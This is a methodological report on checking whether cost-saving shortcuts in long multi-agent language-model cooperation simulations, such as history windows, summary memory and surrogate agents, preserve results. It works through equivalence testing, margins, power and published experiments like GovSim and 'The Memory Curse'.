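# Validating shortcuts in long multi-agent simulations against full-fidelity baseline runs

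## Why long agent simulations are shortened, and what the baseline is

Multi-agent simulations with language models put several copies of a model such as GPT or Claude into a shared environment and let them act over many rounds. A program sends each copy, called an agent, a prompt that describes the situation, takes the reply as a decision and updates the environment. Researchers use these simulations to study whether agents cooperate by giving up a private gain for the benefit of a group, and how this changes as they gain experience of one another. A run's horizon is the number of rounds (or simulated days) it lasts. Trust, retaliation and group norms take time to form, so researchers often need long runs, which are expensive.

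Researchers take shortcuts by cutting or condensing the history that the agents see, or by replacing agents with cheaper models. Validating a shortcut means checking that the conclusion about cooperation would have been the same without it. The natural comparison is a baseline run, in which every agent uses the full language model and sees its complete, uncompressed history.

### What a cooperation result can be

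The simplest setting is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, 1 against 0), but both players score less when both defect than when both cooperate. When the game repeats, a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Against a partner who responds by defecting in every later round, a player's first defection gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 in each round after it. A player can only respond to what it knows about, so the contents of an agent's history matter a great deal here.

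In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three language models play 100-round games of this kind against scripted opponents, repeating each condition 100 times. For each round, they computed the share of games in which the model cooperated. The average of these shares over all rounds is the cooperation rate, the share of all decisions that are cooperative.

Shared-resource simulations extend the dilemma to a group. The best-known one is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took, and then discuss it in free text. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the most the group can catch without reducing the stock is half of it.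 This sustainable catch is 10 tons per agent when the lake is full. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

Results from such simulations come in four forms, and a shortcut can preserve one while distorting another. The simplest is a level, such as a survival rate. In GovSim's standard condition, GPT-4o sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 53.3% of its runs, or 8 of 15 (five runs in each of three scenarios).

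A second form is a ranking of models. GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3 Opus (46.7%) and GPT-4-turbo (40%), but each model led the next by only one run, so a shortcut that flips one outcome could change the order. The broader pattern, that only the largest models sustain the resource, does not hold for newer models. Silverio et al. (2026) found in *Reproducibility Study* that the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also sustains it.

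Researchers often run simulations to measure the effect of a treatment. Piatti et al. added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the most that every agent could harvest without shrinking the stock, and average survival time rose by four months. Silverio et al. confirmed the improvement and found that it came mainly from the number in the sentence and less from the moral principle behind it. A shortcut that distorts the outcomes in each condition can still give the right treatment effect if the error is the same size in both, because the error cancels when one outcome is subtracted from the other. But this treatment is stored in the agents' memory, so a memory summary that dropped the number would remove the treatment.

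The most demanding form is a trajectory, the path that cooperation takes over time. When Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to an established group of four, in one run the newcomer took a very large catch on arrival and smaller ones in the following months, after the others had argued with it. An average doesn't show such changes. A cooperation rate of 60% could come from full cooperation for 300 rounds followed by none for 200, or from a steady 60% throughout.

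### How the cost grows

Language models retain nothing between calls, so the simulation must send the history again with every decision. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) points out that this history can become intractably large even in simple games.

The growth is easy to derive. Suppose each round adds k tokens to an agent's history (a token is a word or a piece of one). In round t the agent's prompt then carries (t − 1)k tokens of history. Summing from round 1 to the horizon T gives k·T(T − 1)/2, and N agents together read

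N · k · T(T − 1)/2

history tokens. With 10 agents and 500 tokens per round, a 20-round run takes 0.95 million. A 500-round run takes about 624 million. The horizon is 25 times as long and the reading more than 650 times as much. If each agent carried a fixed memory of 2,000 tokens instead, the 500-round run would need 10 million.

The formula treats k as a constant, so it underestimates the total for large groups. When every agent reads every other agent's messages, k grows with N, and the total also grows with the square of the group size. Piatti and colleagues estimated that one 12-month GovSim run with five agents uses 680,000 input and 124,000 output tokens, which cost $5 with GPT-4o or $30 with GPT-4 at April 2024 prices. Any comparison needs several such runs on each side.

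With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed form of the beginning of a prompt and charges less for that part when a later prompt opens with exactly the same text. Anthropic's documentation page *Prompt caching* lists cached reads at a tenth of the normal input price for most Claude models and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.1; a later version of the page lists a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Caching works well with a complete history, because each prompt is the previous one with new text at the end. It works poorly with a window that slides forward every round, because dropping the oldest round changes the text right after the instructions, and the provider bills everything from there on at the full rate.

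The effect on the 500-round example is large enough to change which design is cheapest:

| Design (N = 10, k = 500, T = 500) | History tokens read | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no caching | 624 million | $6,240 | $3,120 |
| Full history, cached | 624 million | $187 | $326 |
| Last 10 rounds only | 25 million | $247 | $124 |
| Fixed 2,000-token memory | 10 million | $100 | $50 |

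These figures are calculated from listed prices and cover only history input, not the instructions, the agents' replies or the cost of writing summaries. They also assume that every cache lookup succeeds. For that, each agent's turn must come round again within five minutes, the default lifetime of a stored prompt, unless the researcher pays more for a one-hour lifetime. Even so, on Fable 5.1 the cached full history costs less than the ten-round window, so it is worth pricing the cached baseline for a run of a few hundred rounds before giving it up.

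Caching does not shorten the context, so in round 500 each agent still has 249,500 tokens of history in its context. Anthropic states that the response is identical with or without caching, so a cached run is still a baseline run. The context window, the most text a model can take in at one call, limits how long a baseline run can be. At 500 tokens per round, a window of one million tokens fills up around round 2,000, and a baseline run with that model cannot continue past that point.

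### Three shortcuts and what they discard

A history window shows an agent only the most recent m rounds, verbatim. The total number of tokens agents read then grows in proportion to the horizon, at roughly N·k·m·T. Each round disappears completely once it leaves the window. With a ten-round window, for example, an agent in round 51 or later cannot distinguish a partner who defected only in round 40 from one who never defected.

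A summary memory replaces the verbatim history with a condensed text or table, and designs differ in how much they discard. The summary that Goodyear and colleagues tested lists the outcome of every round but drops the agent's own earlier replies, including the reasoning in them. Such a table still gets longer each round. If it needs 50 tokens per round where the transcript needed 500, the total number of tokens the agent reads falls tenfold but still grows with the square of the number of rounds. Only a summary of bounded length avoids this quadratic growth.

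Bounded summaries usually come from a language model, often through compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary during the run, typically when the context nears a size limit. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes selecting items from a history, as a history window does, from generating a new message about it, as a written summary does. It proves that for some kinds of question, generation needs less space for the same accuracy. Both methods have to commit to what they keep before anyone knows what later rounds will require. For example, a summary of a fishing community written in month 20 may omit a promise from month 3 that comes up again in month 40.

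Repeated compaction makes this worse because each new summary is normally based on the previous one, so a detail that is dropped once never returns. A simulation could summarize the stored transcript each time instead, but Tirmazi and colleagues report that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes per call, which defeats the purpose of compacting to save money and time.

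A surrogate agent is a cheap model that is fitted to a language model's decisions and then replaces the language model in the simulation. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, did this for a simulated economy in which each household decides every month whether to work and how much to consume. He gave the households' prompts to a DeepSeek model, collected a few thousand answers for less than a dollar, and fitted a surrogate with twelve parameters: a logistic function with six inputs for each of the two decisions. The surrogate version runs on a laptop, while he estimates that a run with a thousand full language-model agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours.

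Replacing the language model with a function of a few chosen inputs discards the agent's reasoning, its conversation and every other influence on its choices. That may be harmless when households react to an inflation rate, but a function of six numbers probably couldn't replace GovSim's town meetings, where the agents persuade one another to accept a quota. A milder variant keeps the language model but queries it once for a whole group of similar agents, called an archetype, and so loses the variation within the group. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) credits archetypes with helping simulations grow from the usual few hundred or thousand agents to much larger populations, but notes that higher fidelity still requires more calls.

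### The baseline is a reference

A departure from the baseline run is not necessarily an error in the shortcut, because models can use long contexts badly and the baseline itself may be wrong. Tirmazi and colleagues use the term context rot for the decline in a model's reasoning as its input grows. They call the point where the decline becomes unacceptable the effective context window, which is often much smaller than the hard limit. A 250,000-token history may therefore fit into the prompt and still be too long for the agent to reason over well.

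Fontana and colleagues had to choose how much of the game's history to show Llama 2. They tested it against an opponent that always defects, reasoning that once the pattern is clear, defection is the only sensible reply. By that standard, they preferred a window of ten rounds to the full history. They could judge which condition was at fault because their standard did not depend on the baseline. Most social simulations have no such standard, so comparing a shortcut with the baseline can show only that the shortcut changed the result, or that any change was smaller than a tolerance fixed in advance.

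The baseline also depends on which system the study is about. Coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI routinely compact their contexts, and model providers sell the same function to developers. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes compaction either on request or at a token threshold, and its developer cookbook gives a minimum threshold of 50,000 input tokens. An agent gathering 500 tokens per round would reach that minimum after about 100 rounds. UK AISI's *Compaction* page, in the documentation for the Inspect evaluation framework, gives a default trigger of 90% of the context window.

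If the agents being studied would run with compaction when deployed, the baseline should use the same compaction settings, because a run with complete histories would represent a system that nobody would use. A full-history run is still useful for measuring how compaction affects cooperation. Researchers may be unable to inspect the summaries themselves, since OpenAI describes its compacted item as opaque and not meant for human readers. Those who want a full-history baseline should check their logs to make sure that no automatic compaction took place.

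In GovSim, agents' prompts contain a list of "key memories", short dated notes on catches and agreements, instead of a full transcript. The published results therefore already depend on a form of summary memory, and anyone testing a further shortcut faces the same choice of whether to compare it with GovSim as published or with a version that restores the transcripts.

A baseline run can be faithful to the model yet unlike any human group, and a shortcut can move the outcome closer to human behaviour by accident. Goodyear and colleagues ran a traffic game with 18 agents for which human data exist. When agents saw only their own choices and payoffs, an average of 8.25 took the route that game theory predicts when the prompt held the full transcript, compared with 15.90 when it held the summary. Among human players the figure was 14.82. The reported standard errors are around 3, so the gap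 between the two prompts is less certain than the averages suggest. Taken at face value, the summary is a poor substitute for the transcript but a better model of people, and which of those matters depends on what the researcher set out to study.

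## What it means for a result to survive, and how to test it

Language models' output is partly random, so two baseline runs of the same simulation rarely give the same numbers. Before testing a shortcut, researchers must therefore decide which quantity should match the baseline and how closely.

### Levels of agreement

Social scientists met this problem long before language models. In *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996), Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues used a large program called Sugarscape to reproduce Axelrod's simulation of how culture spreads. In that simulation, villages on a grid copy traits from their neighbours, and they copy more often from neighbours with whom they share more traits. A run stops when every pair of neighbours shares all traits or none, and its result is the number of distinct cultural regions left. They compared the two programs under twelve settings.

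The programs' results were statistically indistinguishable in eleven of the twelve settings. The exception was a grid of 20 by 20 villages, where Axelrod's program left 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape left 9.23. The researchers traced the gap to a difference they had noticed earlier but thought too small to remove. Sugarscape gave every village one turn before any village had another, while Axelrod's program drew a village at random each time. After they changed this, the results were statistically indistinguishable in every setting. Even before the change, Sugarscape had reproduced the pattern that mattered most to Axelrod, in which the number of regions first rises and then falls as the grid grows.

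From this experience they distinguished three levels of agreement. Numerical identity means two programs produce exactly the same numbers. Distributional equivalence means their distributions of results over many runs are statistically indistinguishable. Relational equivalence means both programs show the same relationships among their results, for example that some measure falls as the population grows.

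A shortcut version of a simulation with language models will not reproduce the full run's numbers exactly, but its deterministic parts should. If a researcher feeds the recorded catches from a full GovSim run into the shortcut version, the fish stock should match the full run's in every month. A mismatch means there is a bug, and this check requires no model calls.

A claim about a level, such as GPT-4o's survival rate of 53.3% in GovSim, needs only the averages to match, which is one part of distributional equivalence. A claim about a trajectory needs the averages to match in each stretch of the run. Claims about rankings or the direction of a treatment effect need only relational equivalence. Claims about the size of a treatment effect fall in between, because they put a number on a relation between two conditions. Relational claims can take far less work to verify, so it helps to settle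 early which kind of claim the study makes.

### Why a non-significant difference is not evidence of sameness

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that two conditions do not differ, and rejects it only if the data would be surprising under that assumption. With few runs, few results are surprising enough to reject it, so a study can "pass" because it is small. Axtell and colleagues noted that this gives investigators an incentive to use small samples.

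In their own data, ten runs of Axelrod's program under one setting left 3.2 regions on average (standard deviation 1.8), and ten runs of Sugarscape left 5.3 (standard deviation 3.9). The difference was not significant, but the 90% confidence interval calculated from those figures runs from about 0.3 fewer regions in Sugarscape to 4.5 more. The data are as consistent with a small difference as with Sugarscape leaving more than twice as many regions.

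Survival rates can be compared less precisely, because each run is recorded only as a yes or a no. Even if a shortcut matched GPT-4o's 8 survivals in 15 GovSim runs, the 90% interval for the difference in survival rates would run from about −30 to +30 percentage points.

The mistake persists in current work with language models. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) started from Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which agents move house when too few of their neighbours resemble them. They had a language model count similar neighbours for one agent, and ran the original and modified versions 20 times each. They used a t-test to compare the share of contented agents at each of 60 steps, found no significant differences and concluded that the two versions produce the same dynamics.

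That conclusion is probably right, though the t-tests do little to support it. Only one of roughly 320 agents used the language model, so whether that agent was content could change the measured share by about a third of a percentage point. Blando and colleagues had also confirmed beforehand that the model counted correctly in simple trials. Their data could have supported a proper claim of equivalence if they had stated in advance how large a difference would matter. They ran enough simulations to keep each 95% interval within 10 points in width, which is enough to estimate the difference between versions to within about 6 points either way at the 90% level.

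### Two one-sided tests

As a remedy, Axtell and colleagues suggested in a note starting from the assumption that the two versions differ and trying to reject it. They recognized that this requires a tolerance, because random variation alone guarantees some difference between samples. The standard procedure of this kind is two one-sided tests (TOST).

Let Δ be the true difference between the shortcut's average cooperation rate and the baseline's. Let m be the equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still count as no difference that matters. The hypotheses are

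H₀: |Δ| ≥ m  
H₁: |Δ| < m

H₀ can be true in two ways, so TOST consists of two tests, each at the 5% level. The null hypothesis of the first is that Δ is −m or lower, and that of the second is that Δ is m or higher. If the researcher rejects both, they may conclude that the difference lies inside the margin.

A simpler way to reach the same conclusion is to compute the 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that it lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in one tail. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5% because the true difference cannot be both below −m and above m.

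With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −3 to 2 establishes equivalence. An interval from 1 to 4 does too, because the shortcut's effect is too small to matter, even though the difference would be significant in an ordinary test. An interval from 6 to 12 shows that the shortcut changed the result by more than the margin. An interval from −8 to 3 is inconclusive, and the only remedy is more runs.

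Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) give an example of equivalence testing from translation research in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*. Professional translators scored documents translated by a single system and documents spliced together from the output of several. The researchers set an equivalence margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale in advance. The average scores were 86.11 for the single-system documents and 86.93 for the spliced ones, and two one-sided tests (TOST) established equivalence within that margin.

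Kim and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to test whether the translation systems ranked in the same order on both kinds of document. This statistic is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. They required the lower end of its confidence interval to reach 0.667, which is the value of tau when five pairs in six agree. The same test would suit a ranking of models by cooperation if there are enough models. Three models form only three pairs, so one reversed pair lowers tau to 0.33.

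### Choosing the margin

Researchers should choose the margin based on the size of the effect they want to detect. Suppose a treatment raises cooperation by 20 points in the baseline, and a researcher shows that the shortcut stays within 5 points of the baseline both with and without the treatment. The two errors might point in opposite directions, so the effect under the shortcut could be anywhere from 10 to 30 points. With a margin of 10 points, it could be as low as zero. Anyone who tests the conditions separately therefore needs a margin well below half the treatment effect.

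The same reasoning applies to rankings. If two models differ by 20 points and the shortcut may shift each score by up to 10, the models could end up level. When the baseline gap is within the noise, as it is between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus in GovSim, no sensible margin exists because the study has not established a ranking that the shortcut could preserve.

Researchers should also fix the margin before they see the data, because the verdict depends on it and they could otherwise pick the margin that suits their argument. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people rate answers from ten models and applied TOST to the eight models with similar scores. All 28 pairs were equivalent at a margin of 5 points, but only 24 were at a margin of 3.

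A margin in percentage points can also mean different things at different levels of cooperation. A shift from 50% to 55% may leave a community working much as before, while a shift from 95% to 100% removes every defection, leaving agents nothing to punish or forgive. If the study examines how agents respond to defection, the margin should apply to the rate of defection.

### How many runs it takes

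The number of runs needed follows from the interval rule. Suppose a researcher makes n pairs, each with a baseline run and a shortcut run from the same starting conditions, and the differences within pairs have standard deviation sd. The average difference then has standard error se = sd/√n, and TOST succeeds if the observed average is within m − 1.645·se of zero.

If the true difference is zero, the probability of success (the power) is

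2Φ(m/se − 1.645) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For a power of 80%, Φ has to equal 0.9, because the 20% of failures divides equally between estimates that are too high and estimates that are too low. The value at which Φ reaches 0.9 is 1.282. Solving for n gives

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) · sd / m)²

With a standard deviation of 20 points and a margin of 5, the researcher needs 138 pairs. With a margin of 10, the researcher needs 35, because doubling the margin cuts the number of pairs to about a quarter.

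| sd of the paired differences | Margin 3 | Margin 5 | Margin 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 pairs | 35 | 9 |
| 20 points | 381 | 138 | 35 |
| 30 points | 857 | 309 | 78 |

The formula treats the standard deviation as known. Estimating it from the same runs requires one or two more pairs, which matters mainly for the smallest entries.

These numbers are large for the field. Piatti and colleagues made five runs per scenario. In the 500-round example of the previous section, the cached history of one baseline run cost $187 on Claude Fable 5.1, so the baseline history alone would cost about $26,000 for a 5-point margin and about $6,500 for a 10-point margin. For a survival rate near 53%, a 10-point margin needs about 427 unpaired runs in each condition.

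The test needs even more pairs if the true difference is not zero, because the interval then has less room on one side. If the shortcut really lowers cooperation by 2 points, only 3 points of a 5-point margin remain on that side. With a standard deviation of 20, the number of pairs needed rises from 138 to about 275. A researcher who expects the shortcut to have a small effect should account for it when choosing the number of pairs.

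The standard deviation has to come from a pilot, and the pilot should cover both conditions because the standard deviation can differ between them. *The Memory Curse* (2026), a paper on how the length of the history affects cooperation, reports that the standard deviation of GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 0.5 points with one past round of history and 11.4 points with five.

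### What published claims of equivalence leave out

No published study appears to apply an equivalence test to a shortcut's cooperation results, though such a test could easily have gone unnoticed in an appendix. The closest work in subject varies the agents' memory directly. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), for example, uses four formats for the same game history. The best evidence on how researchers support claims of sameness comes from a neighbouring field, language model compression.

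Developers who compress a model, by storing its parameters with less precision or removing some of them, often announce that its quality has barely changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), a single-author preprint, audited 17 such claims from method papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, one of which turned out to be ineligible. None of the other 16 had a margin declared in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a measured result rather than a tolerance. None was published with the answers to individual test questions on which it rested, so no outsider could repeat the comparison. The audit did not find any of the claims false, and most of the evaluations that Singh could assess were large enough to support a margin of 2 points.

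The averages hid many changes in individual answers. Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. He calls the share of questions that one model got right and the other got wrong "churn". Typical churn was about five times the typical difference in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, yet in 128 of these the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, compression turned 17.17% of answers from right to wrong and another 17.17% from wrong to right, which left accuracy unchanged.

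A shortcut can produce the same cancellation. If a summary memory makes forgiving agents harsher and harsh agents more forgiving, the cooperation rate may not move at all. Singh proposes a reporting standard of five lines for compressed models, and each has a counterpart for simulations:

| Standard for compressed models | Counterpart for a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Declare a margin | State the largest acceptable change before making any runs |
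| Run the paired equivalence test at that margin | Apply TOST to pairs of runs |
| Report churn beside the net difference | Report how many pairs changed outcome in each direction |
| Give the sample size and the size required | Count runs, and give the number that the margin requires |
| Release the result for every test item | Release every decision in every run |

Singh's sample sizes are too small for the power he reports. He uses the formula above with 0.8416 in place of 1.282 and describes the result as 80% power at a true difference of zero, but 2Φ(0.8416) − 1 is 0.60, so the power is 60%. The value 0.8416 is right when the true difference lies well towards one edge of the margin, because failures then occur almost entirely on that side. For 80% power at a true difference of zero, every sample size should be about 39% larger. In his main example, which compares two compression methods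 on a set of mathematics problems, the requirement rises from 2,730 problems to 3,781.

The correction does not change the outcome for any of the claims he assessed. At his central estimates of churn, ten of the eleven evaluations could detect differences of 0.9 points or less, so they still comfortably meet a 2-point margin. The eleventh did not meet that margin even before the correction.

### The run is the unit

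Ten agents playing 500 rounds make 5,000 decisions, and it is tempting to treat these as 5,000 observations. They are far fewer. Agents in a run react to one another, so an early quarrel can lower cooperation for everyone until the end. Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between runs. With k decisions per run and an intraclass correlation of ρ, a run is worth

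k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent decisions. If ρ is 0.1, a run of 5,000 decisions is worth about ten. Extending the run would barely help, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ.

Treating decisions from the same run as independent can make the standard error far too small. Suppose ten runs have an average cooperation rate of 50%. Treating all 50,000 decisions as independent gives a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, while the correct figure is about 5. With the smaller figure, almost any shortcut would appear either significantly different from the baseline or clearly equivalent to it, depending on where the average happened to fall. The safe procedure is to compute one number per run, such as its cooperation rate, and analyse those numbers.

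Singh found a similar pattern in compressed models. He compressed each model five times with each method, changing only the random sample of text used for calibration. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with thousands of questions, accuracy varied between these repetitions by 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error calculated from the questions. In five of eight comparisons, the choice of sample alone could reverse which of two compression methods scored higher, so testing one compressed copy per method was not enough to rank them reliably.

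Pairing runs may reduce the number needed. Researchers often give both runs of a pair the same seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws, so that luck affects both alike and cancels out when the runs are compared. This works while the two runs stay in the same situation. Once an agent makes a different choice in one run, the later prompts differ, and the same random draw can select a different word. After that, a shared seed helps only with events that the agents cannot influence, such as a fixed schedule of droughts.

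The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the two runs in a pair are correlated. If runs vary with a standard deviation of about 14 points in each condition and the paired runs are uncorrelated, their differences have a standard deviation of 20, and a 5-point margin requires 138 pairs. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of pairs to 69. Researchers can use a pilot to check whether any correlation remains by the end of the run, and should assume there is none if they have not measured it.

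### The noise floor

To interpret a difference between a shortcut run and a baseline run, researchers need to know the noise floor, which is how much two baseline runs differ from each other. This is especially important for churn. If a model survives in 53% of its baseline runs, two independent baseline runs will disagree about survival about 50% of the time, so a shortcut that changes the outcome in half of all pairs is within the noise floor. In the compression audit, the original model gave fixed answers to the same questions, so churn measured the effect of compression more directly.

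Researchers also need the noise floor to interpret measures of distance, because these can never be negative. Suppose a researcher plots the average cooperation rate in each round for both conditions and measures the average gap between the curves. Random variation makes that gap positive even if the shortcut changes nothing. Repeatedly splitting a large set of baseline runs into random halves shows how large a gap to expect from chance alone. Each half should contain as many runs as each condition in the shortcut comparison, since smaller groups produce larger gaps by chance.

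If the shortcut's gap falls within this range, that shows only that the difference is non-significant. To establish equivalence, the researcher has to set a margin for the gap too and show that the upper end of the gap's confidence interval lies below that margin. For such cases, Axtell and colleagues recommended the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the runs already made.

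Baseline runs made at different times can also reveal whether a provider has changed the model. If all the baseline runs come from March and all the shortcut runs from June, a change between those months would look like an effect of the shortcut. Alternating baseline and shortcut runs avoids this problem.

The program that reads the agents' replies deserves the same attention. Singh scored the same 1,000 answers with two different rules for extracting the final number, and measured accuracy was 23.2% with one and 56.6% with the other. Agents with a summary memory may phrase their replies differently from agents with a full transcript. If the simulation counts every unreadable reply as a defection, a change of phrasing will look like a fall in cooperation. Researchers can rule this out by reporting the share of unreadable replies in each condition.

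### What equal averages can hide

Cooperation tends to reinforce itself, and so does its breakdown, so runs may end with either high or low cooperation and few in between. Suppose half the baseline runs end near 90% cooperation and half near 10%, while every shortcut run stays near 50%. The averages are the same and will pass TOST with enough runs, even though no shortcut run reaches either of the baseline outcomes.

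A histogram of the run-level rates shows this. If it has two peaks, the researcher should treat the share of runs ending in each state as a separate outcome with its own margin. A general test for differences between distributions is a weak substitute. Axtell and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 40 runs per program, it detected a difference only if that gap exceeded 30.4 percentage points, so a shortcut could move 12 of 40 runs from cooperation to collapse without a significant result. Rare collapses are even harder to compare.

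Trajectories need a similar division, and a researcher can split a 500-round run into five blocks of 100 rounds and require equivalence in all of them. Because every block has to pass, this does not raise the risk of falsely claiming equivalence, but it lowers the power. Five independent tests with 80% power each all succeed only 33% of the time. Restoring the overall power to 80% takes 215 pairs instead of 138, or somewhat fewer if the blocks are positively correlated.

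Two conditions can also agree because the outcome is at its maximum or minimum in both. *The Memory Curse* lists several models that cooperated in 100% of their Prisoner's Dilemma decisions at several history lengths. Any shortcut that changed the history length within that range would pass an equivalence test, but the researcher would learn nothing about how it affects retaliation.

Kim and colleagues guarded against this with a positive control. They showed raters matched passages and asked which one read as the work of a single translator, and the raters picked the coherent passage in 87.3% of trials. The splicing was therefore noticeable, and the scores were equal because the scoring method had failed to detect it. In a simulation, a researcher could add a deliberately destructive shortcut, such as deleting all mention of past defections. If the cooperation rate still stays within the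 margin, the game is a poor test of memory.

### Whether a treatment effect survives

Many studies care less about the level of cooperation than about what changes it. To test whether a shortcut preserves a treatment effect, researchers need four sets of runs: with and without the treatment, under the baseline and under the shortcut. The quantity to test is the difference of differences,

(treated − untreated under the shortcut) − (treated − untreated in the baseline)

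and its 90% interval has to lie inside a margin chosen for the effect.

A significant treatment effect in both versions is not enough to show that the result survived, because the effect could be 30 points in the baseline and only 8 under the shortcut. If the effect is significant in only one version, that doesn't prove the shortcut changed it, since the two estimates may differ by very little.

This test needs many runs because all four averages contribute uncertainty. If runs are unpaired and vary by about 14 points in each condition, a 5-point margin requires 275 runs per condition in each version, or 1,100 in all. Comparing the level of cooperation in one condition requires 276 in all. If the study claims only that the treatment raises cooperation, relational equivalence is enough, and the researcher can test for it by checking for a positive effect in each version separately. For a true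 effect of 20 points, about eight or nine runs per condition give each version 80% power.

Whether a result survives can also depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose a treatment raises cooperation from 50% to 70% in the baseline and from 90% to 96% under the shortcut. The effect shrinks from 20 percentage points to 6, but it hardly changes when measured in odds, the ratio of cooperative to uncooperative decisions. The treatment multiplies the odds by 2.3 in the baseline and by 2.7 under the shortcut. Both descriptions are correct, so the researcher has to specify the scale along with the margin before making the runs.

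## Experiments that vary how much history agents see

*The Memory Curse* is the widest test of history windows. Copies of each of seven open models played one another in four games for up to 500 rounds. The agents saw only the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and each combination of model, game and window was run three times. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, so agents had a reason to care how their partners would respond.

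One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Public Goods Game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is split equally among all three. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant also gains 2 points and the higher claimant loses 2. Cooperating means claiming 5. In the Trust Game, two players get 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 20.

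### What longer windows did to cooperation

Lengthening the window from 2 rounds to 80 lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, by 3 to 85 percentage points (median 39). In the other ten, the cooperation rate changed by at most 1.3 points and was about 98% or higher at both lengths, so they are weak evidence that windows are harmless.

The table gives cooperation rates for some of the combinations. In the last two columns, the agents gave only a decision, with no written reasoning.

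| Game and model | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds | 2 rounds, no reasoning | 80 rounds, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% | 96.8% | 25.3% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public Goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% | 79.6% | 9.0% |
| Public Goods, Gemma-3-12B | 74.0% | 75.0% | 53.0% | 0% | 0% |
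| Traveler's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.8% | 100% | 12.6% | 79.6% | 15.7% |
| Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust Game, Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% | 60.5% | 44.9% |
| Trust Game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 98.0% | 90.2% | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers planning a shortcut can estimate its error by comparing a practical window with the longest one available. In all 18 affected combinations, agents cooperated more with ten rounds of history, the length Fontana and colleagues preferred for Llama 2, than with 80. The median difference was 17 points, and in 12 combinations it was more than 10. A study that used the ten-round window would have overstated cooperation.

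The window also changed the models' ranking. In the Trust Game, GPT-OSS-120B came second of seven with a two-round window and fourth with an 80-round window, while Mistral-7B rose from sixth to second because its rate hardly changed. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.43, below the 0.667 that Kim and colleagues required in their translation study.

Very short windows gave erratic results. In the Public Goods Game, Gemma-3-12B never contributed when it saw one past round, but contributed 74% of the time when it saw two. With the same change, Llama-4-Scout-17B went from 0.4% to 99.2% in the Traveler's Dilemma. A window of one or two rounds is therefore unsafe, even where windows of ten and 80 rounds give similar results.

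### How close the longest window comes to a baseline

No condition in *The Memory Curse* is a baseline run as this report defines it. An 80-round history covers only 16% of a 500-round run. The history lists only actions and payoffs, so agents never see the reasoning they wrote in earlier rounds.

The 80-round results also can't stand in for complete histories, because cooperation was still changing at that length. It was lower with 80 rounds of history than with 40 in 17 of the 18 affected combinations, and by more than 5 percentage points in six of them. Where cooperation had already fallen to 2% or 3%, it could not fall much further. Elsewhere, the rate under a full 500-round history could be noticeably lower than the 80-round figure.

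This problem has a partial workaround. An agent with an 80-round window sees every earlier outcome until round 81, so the record of play is complete for the opening rounds of those runs. The published cooperation rates are averages over the whole run and don't show those rounds separately, but anyone with the round-by-round data could use the opening rounds to check shorter windows.

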